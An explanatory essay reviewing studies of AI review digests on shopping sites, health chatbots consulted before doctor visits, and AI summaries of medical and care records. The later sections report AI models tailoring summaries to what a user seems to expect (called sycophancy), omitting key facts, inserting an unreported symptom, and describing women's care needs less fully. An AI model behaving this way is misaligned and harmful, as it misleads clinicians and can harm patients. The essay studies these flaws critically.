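Digests seem to increase purchases. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which purchase rates rose when users had digests. Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. Comparing more hotels could help people find one that suits them, but reading fewer reviews makes them less likely to notice what a digest omits.

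Researchers studying Amazon have had to work from public data. In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang followed 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024, about 40 percent of which received digests. They used a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if monthly sales rise from 100 to 130 for products with digests and from 100 to 112 for the others, the method attributes 18 of the 30 extra sales to the digests. Wang and Wang estimated that digests increased sales by about 16 percent, inferring sales from Amazon's sales ranks.

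The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without digests. Wang and Wang argue that sellers couldn't choose whether to have one, which rules out self-selection. But Amazon may have started with products that were gaining reviews quickly, and their sales might have grown anyway. Two of the study's checks make this less likely. Sales in the two groups had moved together before August 2023, and clicks on the product pages didn't change significantly afterwards. A product that was becoming more popular should have received more clicks.

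The increase was larger for products whose ratings varied more. A digest may be most useful when reviewers disagree, because working out why they disagree takes time. Or it may play down the disagreement and make the product look safer than it is, which would also raise sales.

### Digests change what later customers write

Digests can also affect the reviews that future digests will draw on. TripAdvisor began to put digests above the reviews of some hotels in November 2023, while Expedia had none. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues) compared reviews of the same 619 American hotels on both sites, three months before and after the change. If a hotel had renovated its rooms or hired better staff, guests should have mentioned it on both sites, so a change on TripAdvisor alone suggests that the digests caused it.

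After the digests appeared, the number of new reviews on TripAdvisor fell by 18 percent relative to Expedia, and the reviews became about 4 percent shorter. The average rating rose by 0.056 stars. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. It fell by 2.1 points for hotels with fewer than four stars and did not change significantly for hotels with four or more stars.

The loss of strongly negative reviews could account for much of the higher rating, even if the hotels did not improve. If those reviews are about three stars below the others, a drop of 1.2 percentage points in their share would raise the average by roughly 0.036 stars.

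Cheng and colleagues suggest that some guests who saw a digest no longer felt a need to write a review, while others imitated the digest. New reviews did become more like the digests in topic, tone and length. But topic similarity rose by just 0.007 on a scale that runs up to 1, and the rise was clear only among inexperienced reviewers.

The comparison with Expedia can't rule out other changes that TripAdvisor made that winter, such as how it asked guests for reviews. The digests' average sentiment of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1, doesn't establish the positive bias that the researchers describe, because an accurate digest of a good hotel would also be glowing. Quan and Shen's comparison of hotel digests with their source reviews is better evidence of a positive skew, although Holtz objects that they generalised from one dataset and one summarisation model.

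If the effect is real, comparing a digest with its source reviews can miss the skew. TripAdvisor builds its digests from recent reviews, an average of 65 per hotel in this study. When unhappy guests stop writing reviews, the next digest can represent the remaining reviews perfectly and still be more positive than the guests' experience. Three months of data can't show whether this repeats and grows or levels off.

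Digests may not affect reviews the same way everywhere. Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, studied women's sweaters on Amazon and found that digests increased the number of later reviews and didn't significantly change ratings. One possible explanation is that digests increased sales, which could raise the number of reviews even if each buyer became less likely to write one.

### Separating skew from the other effects of a digest

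In 2023 Amazon told Bloomberg that its digests were increasing sales, while sellers complained that the digests exaggerated faults. Both claims could be true. A digest saves time, so some shoppers who would have given up may buy. It may also reassure them that many other people have bought the product and that somebody has checked the reviews. Any skew in the digest can also raise or lower sales. A study that compares sales with and without digests measures only the combined effect.

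The experiment on AI labels that Holtz discusses took place on a car-shopping site in Asia, and it shows how misleading the total can be. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to see no summary or one of six kinds. Some summaries gave a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others gave only its strengths. The researchers also varied the label. Purchases per 1,000 shoppers were:

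| Content of the summary | No label | "Human Editor-Generated" | "AI-Generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Strengths only | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Without any summary, the site had 2.8 purchases per 1,000 shoppers. An AI-labelled summary of both strengths and weaknesses reduced that by 1.1, while one that listed only strengths increased it by 1.2. Leaving out the weaknesses therefore added 2.3 purchases per 1,000 shoppers. If the site had tested only the summary of strengths, it might have concluded that summaries help people decide.

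That difference of 2.3 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although it rests on only 87 purchases in one group and 38 in the other. Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses added just 0.7, which could easily be chance. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believe an AI system has processed many reviews, so they assume the weaknesses it lists are widespread. This would explain why the omission mattered most under the AI label, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

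The summaries that gave both sides may not have been faithful either. The researchers' example gives strengths and weaknesses about equal space, but the cars had an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. If most reviewers had few complaints, equal space exaggerates the faults, and some of the 2.3 comes from removing that exaggeration. The cars also cost about $62,000 on average, so the results are a poor guide to how people buy inexpensive products such as garlic presses.

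A shop could isolate the effect of the skew by randomly assigning customers to see its usual digest, one that people had checked against the reviews, or no digest. Records of which reviews each customer opened would show how much reading the digest replaced. The shop could also track returns per sale, which should fall or stay level if digests raise sales by matching people with products they like, but rise if digests raise sales by hiding faults.

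Outside researchers can't run that experiment, but they can save the digests and reviews of many products every week. Sometimes a new digest will stress a feature that few reviewers mention, or sound positive when the reviews are negative. The researchers could then compare the change in that product's sales with the change for products whose digests still match their reviews. All the products have digests throughout, so the effects of simply having one, such as saving shoppers time and reassuring them, should mostly cancel out. However, a digest usually changes because new reviews have arrived, and shoppers can read those too, so the reviews themselves may affect sales.

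## Patients who consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor

A review digest can sway a shopper directly, but a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually still needs a doctor to agree to a prescription or a test. The doctor, who knows far more medicine than the patient, may correct any skew in the chatbot's advice. In June 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether the skew persists after the patient talks to a doctor, at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in southwest China.

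Patients there book specialists directly, with no family doctor to advise them first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. Forty-four percent of the patients were farmers, and probably few had used such a tool before. A chatbot therefore had more room than usual to influence them. A start-up had built it on a general-purpose language model, and patients who were offered it received a link as soon as they booked online, on average a day before the visit.

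To detect spillovers, the researchers randomised first the doctors, 117 exposed and 62 unexposed, and then the exposed doctors' appointments. This produced three groups:

| Group | Doctor | Chatbot offered | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

Chen (2025), in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, registered the plan in advance, with prescriptions and diagnostic tests among the primary outcomes. The experiment ran for a month instead of the planned two weeks. Extending a trial can bias it if the researchers have already looked at the results, but the fall in prescriptions was too large relative to its margin of error for this to explain it. Visit length, also a primary outcome, isn't in the paper's main tables.

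### What the chatbot told patients

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits for which it was offered, or 17.1 percent. Two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Four in five conversations consisted of one message and one reply.

It was usually the chatbot that brought up drugs and tests. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11 percent of their messages and tests in 9 percent, while the chatbot raised each of them in more than 58 percent of its replies. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply recommended the treatment or test and whether it raised a caution. These are the results, in percent of the replies that mentioned each topic:

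| Topic | Recommended without caution | Recommended with caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| General medicines | 19.1 | 44.2 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| Antibiotics | 7.8 | 13.4 | 74.2 | 4.6 |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine (TCM) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 87.0 | 5.3 |

Overall, the chatbot gave cautions in 90.8 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 87.6 percent of its mentions of antibiotics, but in only 3.3 percent of its mentions of tests.

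The classification rules probably make this contrast look sharper than it was. In one reply, advice to get a blood count if a fever lasted beyond the third day counted as a recommendation without caution, although it was conditional. "Self-use of antibiotics is not recommended" counted as a caution, although it doesn't discourage taking antibiotics that a doctor prescribes. Still, different rules probably wouldn't remove a gap this large.

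### What changed at the visit

Care shifted in the same direction as the advice:

| Outcome | Average share of visits | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| TCM prescription | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotic prescription | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
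| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The change in return visits could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be.

To estimate the effect on users, Chen and colleagues essentially divided the effect of the offer by the take-up rate. Across 5,828 visits, a 4.6-point fall in the prescription rate means about 268 fewer visits with a prescription. If all of these came from the 998 visits with chatbot use, the fall among users was 268 ÷ 998, or 27 percentage points. The same calculation for tests, with about 157 additional visits, gives a rise of 16 points. The margins of error are wide, running from roughly 19 to 34 points for prescriptions and 7 to 25 for tests.

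An effect of 27 points is very large, given that users usually received only one reply from the chatbot. If users would otherwise have received prescriptions at the average rate, the share who received one fell from 87 to 60 percent. Part of the effect may have come from the hospital's separate message encouraging patients to prepare. If the message alone prevented a prescription in 1 percent of the 4,830 visits where nobody used the chatbot, it would account for 48 of the 268 prevented prescriptions, and the effect on users would be 22 points.

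The drop in TCM prescriptions is even harder to explain by the chatbot's warnings. Prescriptions fell by an estimated 13 percentage points among users, but at most 119 of the 956 conversations the researchers could analyse (12 percent) contained a caution about TCM. Even if every patient who read a caution would otherwise have been prescribed TCM, and none of them were, the cautions would not quite account for the whole drop. Patients may have applied warnings about other drugs to TCM. The true effect may also be smaller, since the estimate has a range of about 5 to 21 points.

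None of these doubts affect the 4.6-point effect of the offer itself.

### Which doctors responded

After the experiment, the researchers asked doctors about their attitudes. The effects of the offer, in percentage points, differed greatly between doctors:

| Doctor's view | Prescriptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' own medical knowledge is "very helpful" | −10.4 | +9.4 |
| It is less helpful than that | −3.5 | +0.7 |
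| Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow recommendations | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| Does not strongly agree | −6.8 | +4.6 |

Prescriptions fell by 3.2 points even among doctors who insist on their authority, so Chen and colleagues' description of the effects in this group as "largely absent" is too strong for that outcome. For tests, the difference between these doctors and the others could be due to chance.

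The survey came after the experiment, which may have influenced the answers. A doctor who had just met several well-prepared patients might be more likely to call their knowledge helpful. Prescribing records from before the experiment avoid this problem. Among doctors who had prescribed more TCM than was typical for their department, the offer reduced TCM prescriptions by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 among the rest. For antibiotics, the reductions were 2.2 and 0.3 points. Part of the difference arises because a doctor who rarely prescribes antibiotics has few prescriptions to cut.

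A patient's use of a chatbot could lead a doctor to order a test in at least two ways. The patient may ask for one, or the doctor may order it to guard against a complaint from a patient who seems well informed and less deferential. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation because the increase was concentrated among receptive doctors, but they can't rule out the second. In *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, Burtch (2026) registered a field experiment on how doctors respond when patients share a chatbot's diagnosis, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

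### What lasted

The researchers found no spillover to patients without the chatbot. The control and unexposed groups received similar care, and the differences between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. This is less surprising given that the 998 visits were spread over 117 doctors, so each saw an average of only eight or nine users in a month. Doctors might well change their habits if half of their patients arrived with a chatbot's advice.

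Chen and colleagues followed the patients' later visits from October to December 2025, long after the link to the chatbot had expired. Prescribing no longer differed between the groups, but visits by patients from the treatment group were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test. The margin of error for this result includes zero. If the offer affected only patients who used the chatbot, the result implies a rise of about 9 points among them, months after a very short conversation. Some of them may have later used other chatbots, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

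### Less satisfied, but did they comply less?

In a survey after the visit, 84.5 percent of patients who received the offer said they intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice, compared with 90 percent in the other groups. They were also less likely to say that they were very satisfied (83.3 percent, compared with about 86 percent) or that communication was very smooth. After adjustment for patients' characteristics and the doctor they saw, the gap in intended compliance was 4.1 percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in satisfaction could be due to chance.

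Only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower in the treatment group (11 percent) than in the control group (13.5 percent). If satisfied chatbot users were less likely to answer, the survey would make the chatbot look worse than it was. The hospital's records cover all patients and show no difference between the groups in whether patients bought prescribed medicines or completed tests. Patients offered the chatbot may have felt freer to disagree with their doctors without acting on it.

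The doctors had a somewhat different impression. Those in the exposed group more often said that patients described their symptoms very clearly (24.8 against 19.4 percent), but they also reported lower compliance. With 171 doctors answering, these differences are only suggestive. One explanation Chen and colleagues offer is that prepared patients expect more from a nine-minute visit. Another is that doctors are less polite to patients who seem knowledgeable, as an earlier Chinese study found. Patients didn't blame the chatbot, since 84 percent of the users who answered rated it very helpful.

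### Does legal caution explain the tilt?

Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to developers' fear of liability. A developer may face a claim if its chatbot recommends a drug and the patient has a bad reaction, whereas the patient and the health system pay for any unnecessary test it recommends.

The documents they rely on are consistent with this but don't prove it. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) that applied during the experiment lists the goal of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm directly after that of preventing serious harm to users. It also gives wrong medication dosages as an example of an error to avoid. But a developer concerned only with patients' safety might write much the same.

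It is also unclear whether OpenAI's rules governed the hospital's chatbot. Chen and colleagues describe the underlying model as having "a widely used general-purpose architecture", which the start-up adapted for health care. thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the rule to provide information without giving regulated advice applies at the "developer level". A company that builds a product on the model can override default rules at that level, so the start-up could have made its chatbot more or less cautious than OpenAI's own.

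Baker Donelson, a law firm, interprets a later change in OpenAI's usage policies as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The policies prohibit tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. This is better evidence of the motive, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would treat advice to get a CT scan so differently from advice to take amoxicillin, since the rule would apply equally to both.

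To check whether the tilt was limited to one chatbot, Chen and colleagues sent the patients' 957 opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without caution in 92 to 99 percent of mentions. For medicines, the share ranged from 10 to 56 percent. The researchers argue that caution based purely on medical evidence would not vary this much, so the caution must reflect design choices.

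That seems right, but developers can choose caution to protect patients as well as themselves. Two models from the same company, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, differed considerably. Some of the variation also comes from the classification. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug, which counted as a recommendation without caution.

A simpler explanation is that a chatbot can't examine anyone or check their records. Patients can often buy drugs without seeing a doctor, but they can't give themselves a CT scan. A sensible doctor answering messages from strangers would probably also advise them to get a blood test and not to take antibiotics until someone had examined them. Prudence and fear of lawsuits would therefore lead to most of the same advice.

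Emergencies are a better test, because a chatbot whose maker mainly feared lawsuits should send too many people to hospital. Catherman (2026) reports on a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, failed to direct users to the emergency room in 52 percent of the cases that clinicians thought needed it. Legal caution is therefore probably not the main influence on its advice.

Not all chatbots are cautious about medicines. In an experiment summarised by UNSW (2025), researchers posed as patients with unstable angina or asthma in 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. It recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9 percent of the consultations and inappropriate medicines in 57.8 percent. Quite different systems therefore steer patients towards tests, while reluctance to recommend medicines depends more on the system or the illness.

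Liability may well contribute to the tilt, but the experiment didn't test this, because it randomised access to a chatbot and not the reason for the chatbot's caution. Chen didn't mention guardrails or predict a direction in the registration, so the explanation may have come after the results. A more direct test would randomly assign patients to one of two versions of the same model, one with the instruction about regulated advice and one without it.

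### Harm, benefit or neither

Fewer prescriptions could easily be a benefit. Antibiotic overprescribing in China is well documented, and much TCM has weaker evidence than standard drugs do. The reductions were also largest among the doctors who had prescribed these treatments most.

But some patients probably went without ordinary medicines too, because the estimated declines for TCM, antibiotics and opioids add up to 4.1 points, less than the 4.6-point decline in visits with any prescription. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether those patients needed the drugs.

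The fall in return visits is weak evidence that patients did no worse. The fall may be due to chance, and patients who still felt ill could have gone to a different hospital. Total spending per visit was almost unchanged, at half a yuan lower on an average of 206 yuan. The margin of error is about 14 yuan either way, so spending could have risen or fallen by up to 7 percent.

The analysis would be more informative if it used the diagnoses in the hospital's records. A drop in antibiotics for colds would be a clear gain, because antibiotics don't work against viruses, but a drop for bacterial pneumonia would be dangerous. It would also need to measure how often the additional tests found something that changed the treatment. If, for example, 30 in 100 of the hospital's usual tests do so but only 3 in 100 of the additional ones, most of the extra testing would be waste, even though a few patients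 would be diagnosed early because of it.

Without such an analysis, we can say only that the reduction in antibiotics was probably good on balance and that the value of the extra tests is unknown.

### A chatbot that reports to the doctor

Using a chatbot before a visit doesn't always change treatment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA, which ran on a small OpenAI model, interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and wrote a referral report that the specialist read just before the consultation.

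Consultations shortened by 29 percent, from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes. Patients rated ease of communication at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 without PreA, and were more satisfied. The specialists' notes on diagnoses, tests and treatment plans showed no detectable difference.

Nearly everyone assigned to PreA used it, so low take-up can't have hidden an effect. With about 690 people per group, a 16-point rise in testing should have been easy to detect. But Tao and colleagues compared the content of clinical notes instead of counting prescriptions and tests, so the two trials aren't directly comparable.

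The results may differ because the chatbots had different purposes. The Sichuan chatbot gave patients advice that the doctor never saw, and some patients had to raise it themselves in a short visit. PreA mostly collected information and passed it on, so the doctor already knew what the patient had told it. This difference could also explain why satisfaction rose in one trial and may have fallen in the other.

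### When the model knows the answer but the user doesn't get it

In Sichuan, a chatbot's advice seems to have influenced care even though few people used the chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result from an experiment in Britain, in which people who used a capable model did no better than people without one.

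In one study, 1,298 adults read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and said which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or sites such as the National Health Service's.

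When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models, which implies a rate of somewhat under half. All groups identified the right kind of care to seek about 43 percent of the time.

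The conversations show where the answers got lost:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss, of about 26 points, happened largely because people left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

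The second loss, of at least 34 points, happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39 percent were right, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking from the suggestions.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that a written description doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to think clearly. Still, the result suggests that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach its users. People who used the models also did not judge their situations to be significantly more urgent than the control group did, which gives little support to the idea that legal caution pushes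 people to seek more care.

### Judging a health chatbot by its text

Someone who read only the models' answers to the full descriptions would have expected the models to help nearly everyone. Exam scores were no better at predicting how much the models would help. For some of the same conditions, the models scored above 80 percent on medical licensing questions, while the people using them scored below 20 percent.

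Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results on a given scenario were also unrelated to people's results on it. A developer who relied on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated how well people would do and misjudged which scenarios they would find hard.

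Most tests start with a well-described problem, which is part of the difficulty. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's experience and such a description the "preformulation gap". Doctors normally close it by asking questions. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors could correctly diagnose 66 of 80 new patients from the referral letter and the patient's history.

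Real conversations are better material, but expert ratings of them still don't fully capture patients' views. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot on Google's health app, both running on the same model. One led people through a structured preparation for their appointment, and the other only answered questions. Of the people who used the structured version, 73.8 percent felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0 percent of those who used the other. Clinicians who read a sample of the conversations also preferred the structured version, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' own.

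That study can't show which ratings to trust. Two weeks later, the researchers asked people whether their appointment had matched what they expected and whether they had used the topics they prepared, but the answers covered only 95 conversations and didn't include clinical outcomes. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed only 802.

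The hospital in Sichuan is the only place where researchers could compare a chatbot's replies with the care that patients then received. Someone who read the replies could have predicted that patients would get fewer drugs and more tests, but not how large the change would be, because offering the same chatbot raised testing by 9.4 points among doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge and by 0.7 points among the rest.

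## Clinicians who read a summary instead of the record

The specialists in the PreA trial read a model's report just before the consultation but could still ask the patient about anything it left out. A doctor who takes over a confused patient at night can't do that, and neither can a social services manager who decides from the files whom to help first. They depend on the record, which is often too long to read.

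*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, which contained about 580 sentences per stay. A language model compared each sentence with the discharge summary that a clinician had written. About 34 sentences per stay, or 5.9 percent, appeared directly in the summary. Another 30.5 percent supported something in the summary but added a detail that the clinician had left out, such as a measurement or a date. The remaining 63.5 percent had no counterpart in the summary. The model's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians, so these shares are approximate.

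Much of what clinicians leave out of a summary is routine, such as a line confirming that nothing else was wrong, but there is no agreed list of what a summary must include. In a small study in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared model-written summaries with their sources and highlighted important sentences that were missing. They independently picked out only about half of the omissions that the researchers' software had flagged. Either the software flagged too much or the clinicians overlooked a lot, and the study can't show which.

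Hospitals are already adopting tools that summarize patient records, although the effect on clinicians' decisions is still an open question. Epic, a major supplier of electronic record systems, has built one into its software, and Stanford and Penn Medicine have their own.

### Accurate summaries that tilt a decision

Here are two invented summaries of the same patient's record:

- "72-year-old with an anxiety disorder and three visits for chest pain this year, all with normal tests. Now has chest pain again."
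- "72-year-old with diabetes, high blood pressure and a brother who died of a heart attack at 60. Now has chest pain."

Every statement in both could be true, but a doctor would be more inclined to send the patient home after reading the first and to admit them after reading the second. A summary that included all of these facts could still tilt the decision by putting the anxiety first.

Goodman, Yi and Morgan (2024) were early to raise this concern, in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a two-page opinion article in the medical journal JAMA. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes their small demonstration with GPT-4. When they ran the same prompt on the same discharge documents several times, the summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the history they stressed. Summaries of a hypothetical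 patient's earlier admissions also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

Goodman and her co-authors call this second result sycophancy, meaning the model tailors its output to what the user seems to expect. Some tailoring is useful, since a doctor who suspects a heart attack wants to see the cardiac history first. Tailoring is dangerous when the doctor suspects the wrong illness and the summary omits the evidence for the right one.

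They also give an example of a one-word error. A chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever". With fever included, the symptoms match the textbook description of pneumonia, so the summary could lead a doctor to a diagnosis that the original report would not have suggested.

Goodman and colleagues didn't measure any decisions in their article, but they called for clinical studies. They pointed out that tools that only summarise would probably fall outside the US Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules, so developers would have little obligation to run such studies.

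### The same cases in three formats

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, did measure decisions. They took 100 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a case, from medical exam questions and dermatology cases. Each case came in three versions:

1. The original vignette.
2. A conversation in which one copy of GPT-4, playing a doctor, questioned another copy that played the patient and knew only the vignette.
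3. A summary that GPT-4 wrote from the simulated patient's answers.

For each version, three readers answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed further resources such as a lab test, a scan or a referral. No reader saw two versions of the same case.

Readers recommended self-management over 30 percent more and further resources 20 percent less with the summaries than with the original vignettes. They also recommended fewer visits. Four language models that answered the same questions gave similar recommendations on average for all three versions.

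Gourabathina and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. For self-management, percentage points seem more likely. The table shows how often the majority of readers gave the same answer as the majority of models:

| Version of the case | Self-management | Visit | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | 90% | 79% | 95% |
| Simulated conversation | 76% | 88% | 73% |
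| Summary | 64% | 84% | 78% |

Agreement on self-management was 26 points lower with the summaries than with the vignettes. The models' answers hardly changed on average, so the readers' answers must have changed a lot.

Readers also agreed less with one another when they read summaries. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was highest for the original vignettes and fell below 0.21 for the summaries. By convention, a value that low counts as only slight agreement. The models showed the opposite pattern. So the treatment a patient is offered might depend more on who reads the file when it is a summary.

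### Much of the shift came before the summary

The table also suggests that summarising was not the main cause. On further resources, agreement between readers and models had already dropped by 22 points with the conversations, and it recovered slightly with the summaries. On self-management, about half the drop came with the conversations. This is a rough guide, because agreement on visits rose slightly even though readers recommended fewer of them.

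One vignette describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy rash on his eyebrows and around his nose. He has tried moisturisers, but the flaking returns within days. An examination finds greasy yellow scale on reddened patches and white scale across the scalp. The summary refers to him only as "a patient" and omits his age and sex. It records that he tried moisturisers, but not that they failed. It also omits the examination and presents what the doctor saw as something the patient reported. Finally, it includes a denial of allergies that the simulated patient had made up.

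Most of these changes happened in the conversation. The simulated doctor couldn't examine anyone and never asked the patient's age or whether the moisturisers had worked. The later summarising step condensed very little. GPT-4 was prompted to put the patient's answers into the third person without changing the content, and the summaries averaged 85 words, compared with 96 for the original vignettes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cases that reach a doctor through a chatbot's interview than about summaries of long hospital records.

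Lost information would explain the results well, because a rash that a doctor has examined and that has resisted treatment sounds more serious than one that a patient merely describes. Gourabathina and colleagues tested a related idea and found slightly more self-management with summaries that shared more wording with the original, though one might expect the opposite. But the correlation was weak (0.17), and simple cases may be both easier to reproduce and easier to treat at home. Comparing each summary with its own vignette would control for how simple the case is.

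The readers were 36 medical students, almost a third of them in their first or second year. An experienced doctor might notice that a summary contains no examination findings and order tests. The students also couldn't ask for more information, which a doctor normally would do.

People's answers also changed between versions about 20 percent more than the models' did, but this is less informative than it seems. Each model judged all three versions of a case, while different students judged each version, and two students will often disagree even about the same text. Such disagreement affects the count of changed answers much more than the average shift towards self-management.

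The dataset doesn't include correct answers either. If students order too many tests for minor rashes, the summaries may have brought them closer to good practice, though losing information would not normally improve decisions.

### Men's and women's care records

MedPerturb's summaries changed decisions, but it is hard to say which change in the text was responsible. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) isolated the change in the text but did not study decisions.

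Rickman used descriptions that social workers had written of the needs of 617 older people for a London local authority. Llama 3 produced a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and everything else stayed the same. Rickman excluded cases where the swap would not make sense, such as those with a history of mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions under six different length limits. Any consistent difference between the summaries for men and for women had to come from the model.

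Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but those by Gemma, a small Google model from 2024, did. Gemma's summary for one 84-year-old man included "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary for a woman with the same record read "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

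These are the most striking pairs, and the average difference was much smaller. Here is how often some words appeared in Gemma's summaries:

| Word or topic | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Across about 3,700 summaries for each gender, the men's summaries contained roughly one more physical health term for every five or six summaries. Part of the gap may come from the difference shown in the last row. Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", which left fewer words for describing illness.

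The difference arose because the models omitted information rather than inventing it. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a condition that was not in the record. Checking that the record supports every statement in a summary would therefore miss nearly all of this skew.

Rickman argues that women could receive less care as a result, because local authorities allocate services by need and managers form an impression of urgency from the notes. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because no care manager read the summaries. Managers would also normally have an in-person assessment, which Rickman expects to correct some but not all of the false impression. Researchers could test the inference by giving managers one randomly chosen version of each summary and asking how many hours of care the person needs.

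### Clinicians leave things out too

Omission is also the most common complaint about the tools that hospitals use. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians to try Epic's tool on real patients' records and comment on 147 summaries. The physicians were mostly positive, but they reported missing information 46 times and false information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which one of the notes mentioned. Another described a heart valve problem as moderate when a cardiologist had rated it severe.

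The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, so some notes didn't fit. Newer models can read far more, but they still leave things out. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used their own software to propose ten possible omissions in each summary. On average, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 5.6 of the ten per summary as clinically meaningful.

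That sounds bad, but nobody checked the accounts that clinicians had written of the same stays.

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) evaluated both AI and doctors' summaries for British general practice in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Seven doctors wrote records of ten consultations for each of 70 invented patients. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries.

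GPT-4's summaries were less likely than the doctors' to omit important information, probably because they included more. Raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in 41 percent of ratings for GPT-4 and 92 percent for the doctors. This is probably why they slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall, rating them 7.4 out of 10 against 7.0 for GPT-4's. A reader in a hurry can miss an important fact among trivial ones, so fewer omissions don't guarantee a better-informed decision.

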